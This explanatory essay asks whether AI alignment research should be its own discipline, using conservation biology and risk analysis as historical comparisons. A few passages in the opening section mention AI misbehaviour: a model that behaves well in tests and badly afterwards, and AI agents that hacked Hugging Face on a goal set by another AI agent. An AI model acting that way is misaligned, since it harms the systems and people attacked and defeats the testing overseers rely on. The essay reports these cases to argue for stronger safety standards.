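# Should AI alignment be a separate crisis discipline or part of mainstream machine learning?

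## What it means to give a research field institutions, and where alignment stands now

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers, users or society intend, including when those systems are very capable. It is one part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) traces the idea of a preventive research agenda, distinct from building more capable AI, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's writing of 2011 and 2014. Alignment researchers disagree about where such an agenda belongs. Some want a separate discipline, others want to work within machine learning, and a third group would prefer a common society whose members stay in their home disciplines.

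Machine learning is the branch of computer science behind most current AI. Engineers choose a model, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and a score for how well it does a task. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the values to improve the score, so engineers don't write the program's rules themselves. The finished model may translate text, write software or recommend videos, but its makers often cannot explain how it arrives at a given output.

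*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a familiar example of misalignment. A company wants a recommendation system that benefits its users, but nobody defines "benefit", so the engineers measure the time people spend on the platform. Content that leaves people angry, anxious, misinformed or addicted can then score well merely because it holds their attention. The software has no bug in the ordinary sense, and testing it against the same score would not reveal the problem. The system is misaligned because it optimizes for something other than what people wanted from it.

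The stakes rise when AI systems act on their own. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, began hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Levine writes that their goal came from another AI agent, not from a human.

Levine divides building an AI system into five stages: defining the desired behaviour, measuring it, training, testing and deployment. Machine learning researchers mostly work on training and testing. The recommender failed in the first two stages, where Levine sees a need for mathematicians, philosophers and economists. This is one reason it isn't clear which university department, if any, should be responsible for alignment.

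### What institutions do for a field

People can do research for years with only a mailing list, but institutions determine who gets read, hired and believed. Journal editors send submissions to experts for peer review and decide what counts as a contribution. A society holds meetings, gives prizes and may speak for its members in public. Degrees set what newcomers have to know and give employers a credential they recognise. A field's institutions also include research jobs, the funders who pay for them, and shared standards for how much evidence a claim needs.

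Who controls a research field's institutions depends on whether the field is independent or part of a parent discipline, the established field from which it takes its methods and people.

| Institution | In a field that stands alone | Inside a parent discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Journal and peer review | Specialist editors set the scope and pick reviewers | The parent's editors and conference committees judge the work against everything else they receive |
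| Society | Members run their own association | Specialists get a section, track or workshop in the parent's association |
| Degrees | A dedicated programme sets the syllabus | The parent's department sets it, and specialists teach options |
| Jobs | Specialists hire and promote specialists | Colleagues from the whole discipline hire and promote them |
| Funders | Dedicated programmes or donors | General funding panels, in competition with the rest of the discipline |
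| Standards of proof | Specialists write their own and have to persuade outsiders | Specialists inherit the parent's and have to argue for exceptions |

The left-hand column is less free than it looks. Specialists who run their own journal on one donor's money still answer to the donor.

Standards of proof are the least visible item in the table and perhaps the most contested for alignment. A machine learning paper usually succeeds by showing that a system can do something, with a good average score on a public test. Navaie argues that alignment has to show that a system will not do something harmful, even when an adversary pushes it or conditions change. A 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most of AI, but in alignment the remaining 0.1% is the part that matters. A model might also behave well during a test and badly afterwards. Navaie compares this standard with the one in commercial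 aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but does not propose that number for AI because nobody has the base rates to calculate it.

Alignment researchers do not yet seem to work to the stricter standard. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks. Ten papers read by a single coder can't establish a rate (the confidence interval for independent checking runs up to about 28%), but the result suggests that such checking is not routine.

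### Three arrangements and four tests

The first arrangement is a separate crisis discipline, with its own journals, degrees and jobs for people who see themselves primarily as alignment researchers. The biologist Michael Soulé introduced the term "crisis discipline" in 1985 to describe conservation biology. He meant a field whose practitioners must act before they know all the facts, as surgeons must operate without a complete understanding of physiology.

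Alignment could instead be part of mainstream machine learning, meaning the departments, company laboratories, conferences and journals where people ordinarily teach, review and reward machine learning research. An alignment researcher would then be a machine learning researcher who specializes in alignment, as others specialize in computer vision.

A shared society is an association and journal for people from different disciplines who work on one problem without leaving their jobs or fields. The Society for Risk Analysis is an example, for people who study hazards. Levine's paper is aimed at the same kind of person. It groups open problems by mathematical field so that a logician or a probabilist can work on a suitable one without changing profession.

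Four tests allow a comparison:

- Independence: can researchers choose their questions and publish unwelcome findings without putting their pay, careers or access to AI models at risk?
- Credibility: do scientists outside the field, officials and the public have good reason to believe the findings?
- Talent: do enough able people enter the work, get proper training and stay?
- Influence on practice: do the findings change how developers, the companies that train the most capable models, build and release them?

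An institutional arrangement can meet one criterion at the expense of another. For example, a team inside an AI developer can change a model before release, but its members work for the company that wants to release the model.

### Where the research happens in 2026

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the fullest public headcount, dating from September 2025. It estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers were in technical AI safety and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Its author listed the known organisations and made what he or she called an intuitive guess at the size of each, after looking at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The technical figure is closer to a count of alignment researchers, though it also includes some security companies.

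Of the 604 technical positions, about 130 are in university groups, 90 at developers and about 50 in government bodies. More than half, about 330, are at nonprofit institutes, training programmes and small companies. The largest single entry is the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Among the nonprofits, METR, which tests what advanced models can do, has 31, and Apollo Research has 19. Most of the university entries are a single professor's group, such as Dylan Hadfield-Menell's at MIT or Yaodong Yang's at Peking University.

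These numbers are probably too low. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team above 40. Another noticed that the author's revisions had always raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100% higher. The method also makes alignment look more like a separate field than it is. It relies on organisations and groups already known for safety, so it easily misses a professor in an ordinary computer science department who spends a third of the week on alignment.

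Counting papers corrects for some of that. In machine learning, conferences carry more weight than journals, and the three leading ones are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify the 55,794 papers accepted there from 2019 to 2026, and it labeled 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The yearly share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 count leaves out NeurIPS. The categories closest to alignment in the narrow sense (alignment training, methods for supervising capable systems, deception by models, and the theory of agents) total 682 papers, about 1.2% of those accepted. Adding interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, doubles that share to 2.4%.

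These papers increasingly come from outside the known safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a traceable link to a safety organisation, training programme, funder or developer on a curated list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, which is under a sixth. The list is incomplete and the search missed some links, but these gaps are unlikely to explain such a large drop. Most of the recent growth seems to have happened inside mainstream machine learning, among people whom a headcount of safety organisations would not include.

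An older and broader count, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, put safety at a lower share, about 2% of all AI research from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 45,000 articles. ETO, which tracks the world's research literature, trained a model to pick out the articles, used a deliberately broad definition of safety and warned of false positives. The two results are compatible because ETO's data stop in 2023 and cover the whole AI literature, while the conference count covers only the most selective venues.

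Much alignment work never reaches a conference. Researchers post it as preprints, company reports or essays on sites such as the Alignment Forum, where colleagues may respond within hours. The founders of a new journal, the Alignment Journal, criticise the existing venues, though they have an interest in making the case for their own. They say that only the most popular posts on such sites get deep expert criticism, and that universities give no credit for providing it. They also say that conference reviewers are rushed and favour short-term gains in capability, that workshops offer no formal publication that helps a career, and that traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the alignment literature.

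AI developers keep revisiting the choice between a separate alignment team and an integrated one. OpenAI created a "superalignment" team in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024. It formed a Mission Alignment group that September, then dissolved that too in February 2026 and moved its six members to various research and product teams, according to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. OpenAI later put its safety teams under a vice-president for both research and safety. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said this would bring safety into decisions about models and releases earlier and more directly.

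### A journal, a society and no degree yet

Alignment is close to having a dedicated journal. In September 2026 the Alignment Journal announced its editors and began inviting selected papers, and it plans to open submissions to everyone in October. It also plans to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 a paper. Philanthropic funds cover the first year, and a nonprofit, Principles of Intelligence, is hosting the journal until it can operate independently.

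So far this looks like a separate discipline in the making, but the people involved come from universities, nonprofits and AI companies. The senior editors include professors at MIT and University College London as well as researchers at alignment nonprofits. One of them, Benjamin Van Roy, is a Stanford professor who also leads a team at Google DeepMind. The advisers include Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who works at the University of Toronto and on OpenAI's safety team.

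The Alignment Journal will not replace the conferences either. Its editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared, such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. They welcome experiments that test such claims, along with rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems. They will reject benchmark papers without review, as well as interpretability findings that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. Interpretability is the largest category of safety papers at the machine learning conferences, and much of it would presumably have to stay there.

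The nearest thing to a society is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which grew out of a steering committee led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and became a nonprofit in November 2024. It has more than 2,000 members, according to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian affiliate. Its second conference, in Paris in February 2026, drew over 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. Part of its funding comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with a strong interest in the subject, whose *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) records a recommended grant of $1.95 million for general support.

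IASEAI covers much more than alignment. Its conference proceedings contain 58 items, including a study of which tasks people would like robots to take over and another on privacy in language models. The proceedings appear on the website of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the oldest mainstream bodies in the field. AAAI also gave alignment papers a separate submission timetable for its own 2026 conference.

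No university appears to offer a degree specifically in alignment. The University of Florida's *Education* page describes a two-year master's in AI safety, still in development, which the university calls the first interdisciplinary one. Students would take three certificates, in the ethics of technology, safe AI and governance, and finish with a project alongside industry. The *AI evaluation programme* trains people to assess the abilities and risks of AI models, and its organisers call it a first step toward a formal academic discipline and a first master's degree. The University of Oxford's *Faculty of Law and DPIR launch new MSc* announces a degree in a related subject, law, governance and AI, with first entry expected in 2027–28. Fazl Barez also taught *AI Safety and Alignment*, a five-day intensive course, at Oxford in October 2025, with guest lecturers including some from Google DeepMind.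 Most newcomers still take a degree in another subject and learn alignment along the way, often through a short research fellowship.

AI developers may be the first to give the field shared standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If they do so before alignment researchers agree on a standard of proof, three of the companies whose models need testing will be the first to decide what counts as safe enough.

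## How conservation biology became a separate discipline

Conservation biologists study how to keep species, and the natural communities they belong to, from disappearing. Ecologists, foresters and wildlife managers had worked on parts of that problem for decades. Between 1978 and 1987, a fairly small group of biologists founded a society and a journal for the field, and universities soon added graduate programmes. This is probably the closest precedent for a separate alignment discipline, and biologists have had forty years to debate whether creating a separate field was a good idea.

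### What Soulé meant by a crisis discipline

In *What is Conservation Biology?*, Soulé (1985) defined the field by its goal of providing principles and tools for preserving biological diversity. He wrote that work in a crisis discipline takes intuition as well as knowledge, and compared it to surgery and war. Governments and private organisations were already asking biologists where to put parks and how small an animal population could be and still survive, and politics often forced them to answer quickly.

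Soulé's main example was Western New Guinea, then called Irian Jaya. Loggers and settlers were moving in quickly and the damage would be irreversible, so the Indonesian government decided to create a system of national parks. No biologist had visited two of the largest areas recommended for protection, but they were included because they seemed likely to contain plants and animals found nowhere else. Later expeditions confirmed that they did. The government fixed the park boundaries in 1981, and within four years development had ruled out all but minor adjustments.

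The planners would have learned more about the wildlife by waiting for a survey, but some of it might have been lost in the meantime. In this case, though, their guess was right. Soulé, who got the example from the biologist Jared Diamond, offered no matching case in which biologists acted early and got it wrong. The example shows why people sometimes can't wait for the evidence, but it shows little about how good their intuition usually is.

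An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservation Biology* (2016) shows how this affects standards of proof. Suppose a researcher is testing whether logging old forest reduces the number of northern spotted owls. The researcher could report a decline that isn't happening or miss a real one, and reducing the risk of one error raises the risk of the other. Scientists customarily focus on avoiding false alarms, keeping their probability below 5%. With a threatened owl, missing a real decline may be the worse mistake, although loggers who lost their jobs because of a false alarm would probably disagree. Researchers can't use statistics to decide which error matters more, so someone has to make a moral or political judgment before the test begins.

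An urgent field can still become stricter about evidence as more of it accumulates, and medicine has done so since conservation biology was compared to surgery. Kareiva and Marvier (2012), in *What Is Conservation Science?*, pointed out that doctors had come to rely much less on personal experience and much more on systematic reviews of many studies. They agreed that conservation was still a crisis discipline, but wanted its students to learn the same habits.

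Soulé also compared conservation biology with cancer biology. He thought the line between basic and applied research was artificial in both fields. Researchers in both also take questions and methods from many sciences, including the social sciences. Someone recommending the site of a national park, for instance, should consider the people who already live there and the logging profits the country would give up. In a 2019 interview that appears in Sridhar (2021), *Revisiting Soule 1985*, Soulé said he couldn't remember exactly why he had picked cancer, but thought it was because both names start with C. He said applied science had counted as second-rate at the time, and he had written the paper to give some standing to scientists who were trying to cross over into it.

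### The postulates

A field that has to act quickly needs assumptions to act on, and Soulé proposed two sets. One set, the functional postulates, consists of working propositions about how nature operates, which he drew from evidence, theory and intuition. He expected later researchers to refine them.

| Functional postulate, in plain terms | What follows for conservation |
|---|---|
| Many species in a natural community evolved together | The loss of one species can bring down others, such as insects that live on a single kind of plant |
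| Many ecological processes fail when the area is too small or too large | Species tend to die out faster in small reserves than in large ones |
| In a small enough population, chance outweighs natural selection | A population needs a minimum size to survive |
| Nature reserves cannot sustain large or rare species unaided | Managers have to move animals between reserves, because newcomers will rarely arrive on their own |

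The postulate about small populations came with numerical thresholds. The risk that bad luck in births and deaths will wipe out a population rises steeply below roughly 10 to 30 individuals. Inbreeding does lasting damage when the effective size, which is roughly the number of animals that contribute to breeding, is under 50 to 100. A population gradually loses genetic variation by chance when it is below a few hundred. Soulé and his colleagues had also calculated how large a zoo population must be to keep 90% of its original genetic variation for 200 years, and concluded that most species need at least 15 to 30 founding animals.

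Rules like these are useful in a crisis because a manager can apply them before anyone has studied the species in detail. The US Forest Service was already starting to include such population estimates in its planning.

A person could accept all four functional postulates and still be indifferent to extinction. Soulé therefore added four normative postulates, or statements of value: diversity of organisms is good, ecological complexity is good, evolution is good, and the diversity of life has intrinsic value, meaning value that doesn't depend on its usefulness to people. He acknowledged that nobody could test or prove that diversity is good.

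These values also determined what the field would leave out. Soulé thought that extinctions caused by people were bad, but that natural extinction was neutral or even good, since new species normally make up for the loss. He also excluded the welfare of individual animals. To a biologist, a wounded rabbit is an example of natural selection, and rescuing it does nothing for its species unless very few remain. Soulé wanted conservation and animal welfare to stay politically separate, and he still held that view in 2019.

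Soulé considered the postulate about intrinsic value the most fundamental of the four, but conservation biologists never generally accepted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes interviews with leading conservation biologists that the writer David Takacs published in 1996. David Ehrenfeld, the first editor of the field's main journal, said he couldn't prove that biological diversity had intrinsic value and just believed it. Daniel Janzen thought the idea was a contradiction in terms, because value is a human notion. Kareiva and Marvier later proposed a new set of postulates that gave more weight to human well-being, which began a long dispute over "new conservation". Soulé told Sridhar that he no longer thought intrinsic value existed.

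The discipline survived all this. Its members apparently had to agree that people should prevent extinctions, but could manage without agreeing on why.

### The dispute with wildlife management

Fisheries biologists, foresters and wildlife managers had long managed wild species, so Soulé had to explain why their fields were not enough. He wrote that they had to spend most of their money on commercial and recreational uses of nature. They also concentrated on a few valuable species, such as deer, waterfowl and timber trees, which make up a tiny fraction of living things. Conservation biologists cared about whole communities of species and whether they would last. He granted that the fields overlapped a good deal and that the differences were starting to fade.

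His argument about money is more interesting for anyone designing a research field. He accepted that individual wildlife biologists might believe in the intrinsic value of nature as firmly as he did, but argued that their funding still steered them toward work on hunting and fishing.

Some wildlife managers replied that they were already doing this work, and they had a good case. In *Conservation Biology and the Evolution of a Land Ethic*, Gawlik (1992) found the name in a 1937 paper, where Paul Errington and Frederick Hamerstrom called their own profession, wildlife management, "the new and growing field of conservation biology". Hamerstrom had studied under Aldo Leopold, a forester who argued in the 1940s that species without economic value had a right to continue to exist. Leopold's writing contains much of what Soulé proposed in 1985, including the emphasis on whole ecological communities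 and the demand that ecologists learn economics and history.

Gawlik's best evidence is the fieldwork of Hamerstrom and his wife Frances, another of Leopold's students. In 1957 Frances began watching northern harriers, a kind of hawk, to find out whether they mate for life. They don't, and over the following years she recorded everything from their courtship to the number of voles available to them. She noticed when the birds started behaving oddly and raising few young, even though harriers and voles were still plentiful. She and her colleagues traced the trouble to the pesticide DDT.

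Frederick Hamerstrom had meanwhile joined a programme to keep enough prairie chickens in Wisconsin for hunting. As the birds' habitat shrank, he came to think the real task was to keep them from disappearing from the state. The plan he helped write in 1957 proposed scattering small grassland reserves among working farms, so the birds could nest in the reserves and meet their other needs on farmland. Conservation biologists were still debating in the 1980s and 1990s whether several small reserves are better than one large one.

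Harsher critics accused conservation biologists of putting "old wine in a new bottle" and ignoring what foresters and wildlife managers had learned. Curt Meine's history of the field, in *Conservation Biology for All* (2010), cites Teer in 1988 and Jensen and Krausman in 1993 for this charge. Detractors also called the field a fad that relied too much on models and had too little data to be of practical use. Ehrenfeld answered in 1992 that conservation biology was defined by its goal, and that many specialists found it hypocritical to carry on as usual.

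The critics were right that the ideas were old, but the work of a few outstanding people doesn't show what a whole profession rewards. Gawlik, who himself worked in a university department of wildlife and fisheries, thought that wildlife management had failed to keep up with what the public wanted. He cited a 1990 review in which Slack and Silvy found that the profession's own publications still concentrated on economically important species. The new society filled this gap. Similarly, some machine learning researchers clearly do alignment already, but it is harder to tell whether their departments and conferences favour it.

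Meine, Soulé and Noss (2006), in *A Mission-Driven Discipline*, acknowledge that conservation biology took what it could use from established disciplines to serve one goal, protecting the Earth's biological diversity. Their abstract calls the outcome both a "continuation and radical reconfiguration" of the older relationship between science and conservation. It also credits the field, its society and its journal with prompting change in neighbouring fields, though Soulé, as a founder, was not a neutral judge of that.

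### From a show of support to a global society

Soulé started using the name "conservation biology" around 1976. Two years later he organised the first international conference, which brought academics together with zookeepers and wildlife conservationists. At the second, in Ann Arbor, Michigan, two committees reported on whether the field needed a society and a journal. Participants approved the Society for Conservation Biology by acclamation on 8 May 1985, according to its *History of the Society*. Soulé was already the society's first president when his paper describing the discipline came out that December.

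The first issue of the journal, *Conservation Biology*, came out in May 1987 with 25 papers from the Ann Arbor meeting. A month later, more than 200 people came to the society's first annual meeting in Bozeman, Montana. Universities set up courses and graduate programmes, some funders changed their priorities, and the field's first textbooks appeared between 1993 and 1996.

Governments already needed biologists, which helped the new discipline. *Conservation Biology for All* recounts that the US Endangered Species Act of 1973 and other laws and treaties had given biologists a formal part in public decisions more than ten years before the society was founded. The founders were also lucky in their timing. In September 1986 the National Academy of Sciences and the Smithsonian Institution held a large public forum in Washington, which they had planned independently of the society. The organisers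 shortened "biological diversity" to "biodiversity" for the occasion, which gave the public a name for the new discipline's subject.

The Society for Conservation Biology continued to grow for about twenty years. It created seven regional sections in 2000, opened an executive office near Washington in 2001 and hired its first policy director in 2007. In its strategic plan for 2006 to 2010, the society reported over 9,000 members in 120 countries. In 2012, Kareiva and Marvier put membership at more than 10,000.

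That number may already have been out of date. Carroll (2014) wrote in *Can a Conservation‐Oriented Scientific Society Remain Relevant in the 21st Century?* that membership had been falling since 2008 and had dropped by over a third in five years. If the peak was around 10,000, fewer than about 6,700 members remained.

Carroll had a stake in that explanation, because he had warned in 2009 that the way the society was expanding around the world would make it shrink. He also mentioned other explanations. Members had once joined partly to receive the printed journal, and by 2014 many could read it through their universities. Dues had gone up, and there were more conferences to choose from. Carroll also inferred from their income from membership fees that the Wildlife Society, which represents the older profession, lost members sharply before it stabilised, while the larger Ecological Society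 of America held steady. Since one comparable society lost members and another kept them, the decline is weak evidence about whether conservation biologists should have separated.

The society was worldwide, but its seven sections remained part of a single organisation based in the United States. Many scientists, especially those in government agencies, couldn't afford its global conferences. Regional conferences brought in many of the new members, but according to Carroll, the head office gave the sections little help in running these conferences, and its American base sometimes made it harder for sections elsewhere to win grants.

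In 2020 the Society for Conservation Biology (SCB) spent nine months reviewing its structure with a consulting firm. The society's *SCB Pivots to Become a Truly Global Network* describes the resulting plan, which was to give the sections control of their own membership and local chapters and to share income and costs with them. The society approved the new structure in 2023. In *SCB Transition*, written at the end of her term as president, Adams (2025) reported that the Oceania section had jointly led that year's world congress in Brisbane, but she also said it was early days. The regions now also develop some ideas for the whole society. In January 2026 the board of SCB North America approved a new definition of "conservation", which it hopes the global society will also use.

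### Has the field split in two?

The field did not shrink along with its society. By some measures conservation biology is now larger than ecology, and at least 24 journals are largely devoted to it. A more serious worry is Martínez-Abraín's (2019) claim, in *Rethinking conservation*, that it has split into two almost independent fields. In one, ecologists do research to understand the living world. In the other, governments, charities and foundations try to reach particular targets, such as the recovery of an endangered species. Each side blames the other for how rarely they work together.

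Martínez-Abraín draws on long experience in Spain, where several cities have culled parakeets on the grounds that they harm other animals, although there is barely any evidence that they do. He thinks the real objection is possible damage to crops, and that officials present a social problem as a biological one. But his article is an essay, with no data on how often managers consult research or whether they did so more often in the 1980s.

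The best data concern a different split, between conservation biology and its parent discipline, ecology. *Relationship between conservation biology and ecology shown through machine reading of 32,000 articles* (Hintzen, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2020) analysed the full text of 32,104 papers published from 2000 to 2014 in 16 leading journals in the two fields. The researchers used software to group words that tend to occur together into 50 topics and estimate how much of each paper belonged to each topic. They could then follow the topics over time and see which papers cited which.

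A study of papers from both fields found that they had moved apart, mainly because conservation biology had moved away from ecology. Only 13.3% of conservation papers' citations within the collection were to ecology papers, while 23.3% of ecology papers' citations were to conservation papers. The number of conservation papers with substantial ecological content rose until about 2005 and then fell, even though the field kept growing. Had ecology kept its earlier share, the conservation journals would have published about 1,200 more such papers by 2014. Papers on society and policy increased instead.

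Some of this may be because authors play down the theory in papers they submit to conservation journals, and ecologists send theoretical papers elsewhere. Hintzen and colleagues suspect that ecological theory has also often been less useful than promised. For example, biologists long used the relationship between the size of an area and the number of species in it to predict how many species would die out as habitat disappeared, but it predicts extinctions poorly.

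So there is good evidence that conservation biology drifted away from ecology, at least up to 2014. The split that Martínez-Abraín describes between researchers and managers may also be real, but an analysis of journals can't detect it because most managers don't publish in them. If anything, the growth of research on people and policy suggests that researchers have been moving toward the problems managers work on.

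### What separation gained and what it cost

The clearest gain was in recruiting and training researchers. Meffe (1997), in *Conservation Biology and the Preservation of Biodiversity*, recalled that the new field drew in many "pure" ecologists who would once have considered applied problems beneath them. Universities also began to train students as conservation biologists from the start, whereas the founders had all come from other fields. Young researchers who wanted to work on extinction no longer had to persuade an ecology department that this was real science, or a wildlife management department that species such as beetles were worth spending money on.

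Meffe also thought that competition from the new field had pushed the older ones to reform. Foresters and fisheries scientists took up ideas that had been circulating in their professions for years, and US agencies retrained their staff. If he was right, conservation biologists influenced wildlife management partly by forming a separate field. He said this was his opinion and that the same changes might have happened without them. He had also co-written one of the field's first textbooks, so he was inclined to view it favorably.

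The costs are easier to document. According to Hintzen and colleagues, the ecological ideas that conservation biologists use most still date from the mid-twentieth century, despite forty years of later work by ecologists. This lag was tolerable in conservation biology, partly because much of the later theory was hard to apply. It would be less tolerable in alignment research, where the systems being studied change within months.

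Separation also did not free the field from academic habits. Twelve years after the society began, Meffe complained that conservation biology was still too academic and that universities rewarded safe work that brought in large grants. Much of the practical activity happened outside universities, in government agencies and advocacy groups. In 2019, Soulé similarly complained to Sridhar that conservation biology was turning into a career path, "a way to get a job, a way to publish papers", when for him it had always been a matter of passion. He thought this was inevitable and had no serious regrets about helping to start the field.

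## How risk analysis organized itself without becoming a discipline

Risk analysts estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and help people decide what to do about it. Some study reactor accidents, others floods or chemicals in food. Like conservation biologists, they had to advise governments before the evidence was complete, and in 1980 they founded their own society. But its members mostly kept the professions they had trained in, and more than forty years later they still disagree about whether risk analysis is a discipline.

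Risk analysts often describe a risk as a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. For a nuclear power station, engineers list the ways the cooling system could fail, estimate the probability of each and work out how much radiation would escape. There have been too few serious accidents to estimate these probabilities from past accidents alone, so the engineers combine records of equipment failures with expert judgement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first assessment of this kind for reactors in 1975, according to McDaniels and Small's *Introduction* to *Risk Analysis and Society*.

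### Why governments needed risk analysts

Demand for such estimates grew quickly in the United States in the 1970s. In 1962, Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* alerted the public to the hidden dangers of new technology. Congress then passed a series of environmental laws, and new agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to decide which hazards to control and how strictly.

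Cancer caused the most alarm. The National Cancer Institute tested a large number of chemicals on animals, usually at the highest dose the animals could tolerate, and many caused tumours. Newspapers reported this so often that people spoke of a "carcinogen of the week", as Deisler and Schwing recall in *History of the Society for Risk Analysis Through the Year 2000*. High-school students ran a simple test for genetic damage on foods and household products, and the press called many of these products carcinogens, although the test couldn't show that they caused cancer.

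Officials had to work out what a tumour in a heavily dosed mouse meant for a person exposed to traces of the same chemical. Each agency had its own method. In 1977 five of them formed a group to agree on a common policy, but its proposals caused more controversy. Companies, unions and environmental groups took agencies to court. By the late 1970s risk analysts were working in government, national laboratories, universities, companies and consultancies, but the field did not yet have a society or a scientific journal.

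### A journal in search of an owner

Many of these analysts had trouble publishing. The editors of a journal on genetic mutation, for example, wanted papers strictly about mutation, but risk estimates usually drew on several sciences. Some instead put their work in reports that few libraries held.

In early 1979, Robert Cumming of the biology division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee began asking whether others wanted a journal. He lectured at 11 laboratories in five European countries and later spoke to 40 or 50 scientists in the United States. Nearly everyone liked the idea, and the head of research at another laboratory finally told him to stop talking and act.

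Eleven people met at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington on 1 October 1979. They assumed there would be a journal and spent much of their time discussing who should own it. They worried that scientists would lose control if it belonged to a publisher. Another option was a nonprofit company set up solely for the journal, but most of the group preferred a scientific society. They drafted the society's constitution by marking up a copy of the Society of Toxicology's and incorporated the Society for Risk Analysis in August 1980. The journal, *Risk Analysis*, came out the following spring, and the society had 443 paying members by its first annual meeting in June 1981.

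Soulé thought conservation biologists needed shared values as well as shared knowledge. Members of Cumming's society didn't have to agree on which risks were worth reducing, or at what cost. Cumming hoped the society would be an unbiased meeting point for people who disagreed, though some members already worried that admitting companies could make it a tool of industry.

In 1985 Michael Gough, the incoming treasurer, remarked that few members, if any, would say "I'm a risk assessor" when asked what they did. Most had trained in an established subject and had a job that used it, so they called themselves biologists, engineers, lawyers or mathematicians. They shared an interest and a general approach more than a set of methods. Gough also found it hard to imagine any other organisation that they would all belong to.

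Members had little reason to change what they called themselves. Their degrees came from the older disciplines, and in the 1990s they were still debating whether universities should offer a doctorate in risk analysis.

The society was also fairly willing to let its foreign branches run themselves. Japanese analysts set up a section in 1988 with its own finances, and people could join it without joining the parent society. The European section, formed in 1987, won the same right at the end of 1992. It started its own journal in 1998, but might not have done so if *Risk Analysis* had appointed a European editor. By comparison, the Society for Conservation Biology did not approve a plan to give its regional sections control of their own membership until 2023.

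The Society for Risk Analysis was looser than the Society for Conservation Biology and much smaller. *Interdisciplinary Vision* (Thompson, Deisler and Schwing, 2005) put its membership at a stable 2,000 or so, in 43 countries, when the conservation society reported over 9,000. The risk society's journal had grown from about 30 articles a year to more than 120, divided fairly evenly among the life, physical and social sciences. That is good evidence that the society kept its mix of disciplines, although it doesn't show that members read work from outside their own fields. The society also lost members, especially engineers and people who measure exposure to hazards, to organisations that had split off from it.

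### The Red Book

The most influential shared framework in risk analysis came from outside the society. Congress was unhappy with the quarrels over cancer and asked for a study of how federal agencies assessed risks and whether a body separate from the regulators should do the scientific work. A temporary committee of 14 wrote the resulting report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. The members included a law professor, an employee of a chemical company and someone from the car workers' union. One member, Joseph Rodricks, had been the society's interim vice-president, and two others, Paul Slovic and Warner North, later served as its president.

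The committee divided risk assessment into four steps. Suppose the worry is a chemical in drinking water:

| Step | Question | What the assessor might do |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Can the chemical cause cancer? | Compare tumours in rats that drank it and rats that didn't |
| Dose-response assessment | How does the probability of cancer change with the dose? | Estimate the effect of a low dose from results at high doses |
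| Exposure assessment | How much of it do people take in, and how many people? | Measure the chemical in tap water and estimate how much people drink |
| Risk characterization | How large is the risk, and how uncertain is the estimate? | Combine the dose and exposure results into an expected number of cancers |

Risk management is deciding what to do about a risk once it has been assessed. If an assessor reports that a chemical will probably cause 20 extra cancers a year, officials have to decide whether preventing them justifies the price of new filters. That decision depends on values and politics as well as engineering.

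The committee thought the assessment itself still involved policy. Assessors often run out of evidence and have to choose among plausible assumptions to continue. The committee counted 25 points in hazard identification where this can happen, and another 13 in dose-response assessment. One is whether to count benign tumours. Some probably turn malignant and others probably don't, so counting them all will often make a chemical look more dangerous. A scientist may see this choice as a professional judgement, while an official sees a decision about how cautious to be.

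The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the broader policy questions in risk management. Analysts later adopted the term "default assumption" for a choice that lets them finish an assessment despite a gap in the science.

### One chemical and three answers

*The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the Red Book's first chapter, shows how much a default can matter. An earlier Academy report estimated the dose of a nitrosamine, from a family of chemicals that includes potent carcinogens, that would give cancer to one rat in a million. Nobody can measure so small a risk directly. Even the largest animal study on record, with 24,000 animals, could only find the dose that raised the number of tumours by 1%. Researchers therefore fit a curve to the results at high doses and extend it to lower doses.

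The simplest curve comes from the "one-hit" model, which assumes that a single event in a cell can start a cancer. If *d* is the dose and *q* is a number estimated from the animal data, the probability of cancer is

P = 1 − e^(−qd)

At low doses this is almost exactly *q* times *d*, so halving the dose halves the risk. In the multistage model a cell has to pass through several stages before it becomes cancerous, but the curve is often nearly straight at low doses too. The multihit model requires several hits, so the risk can fall much faster than the dose.

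The middle column below gives the committee's figures, in parts per billion (ppb). The right-hand column applies them to a hypothetical exposure of 0.3 ppb.

| Model | Dose that gives cancer to one rat in a million | Risk at 0.3 ppb |
|---|---|---|
| One-hit | 0.03 ppb | About 10 in a million |
| Multistage | 0.04 ppb | About 7 or 8 in a million |
| Multihit | 2.7 ppb | Less than 1 in a million |

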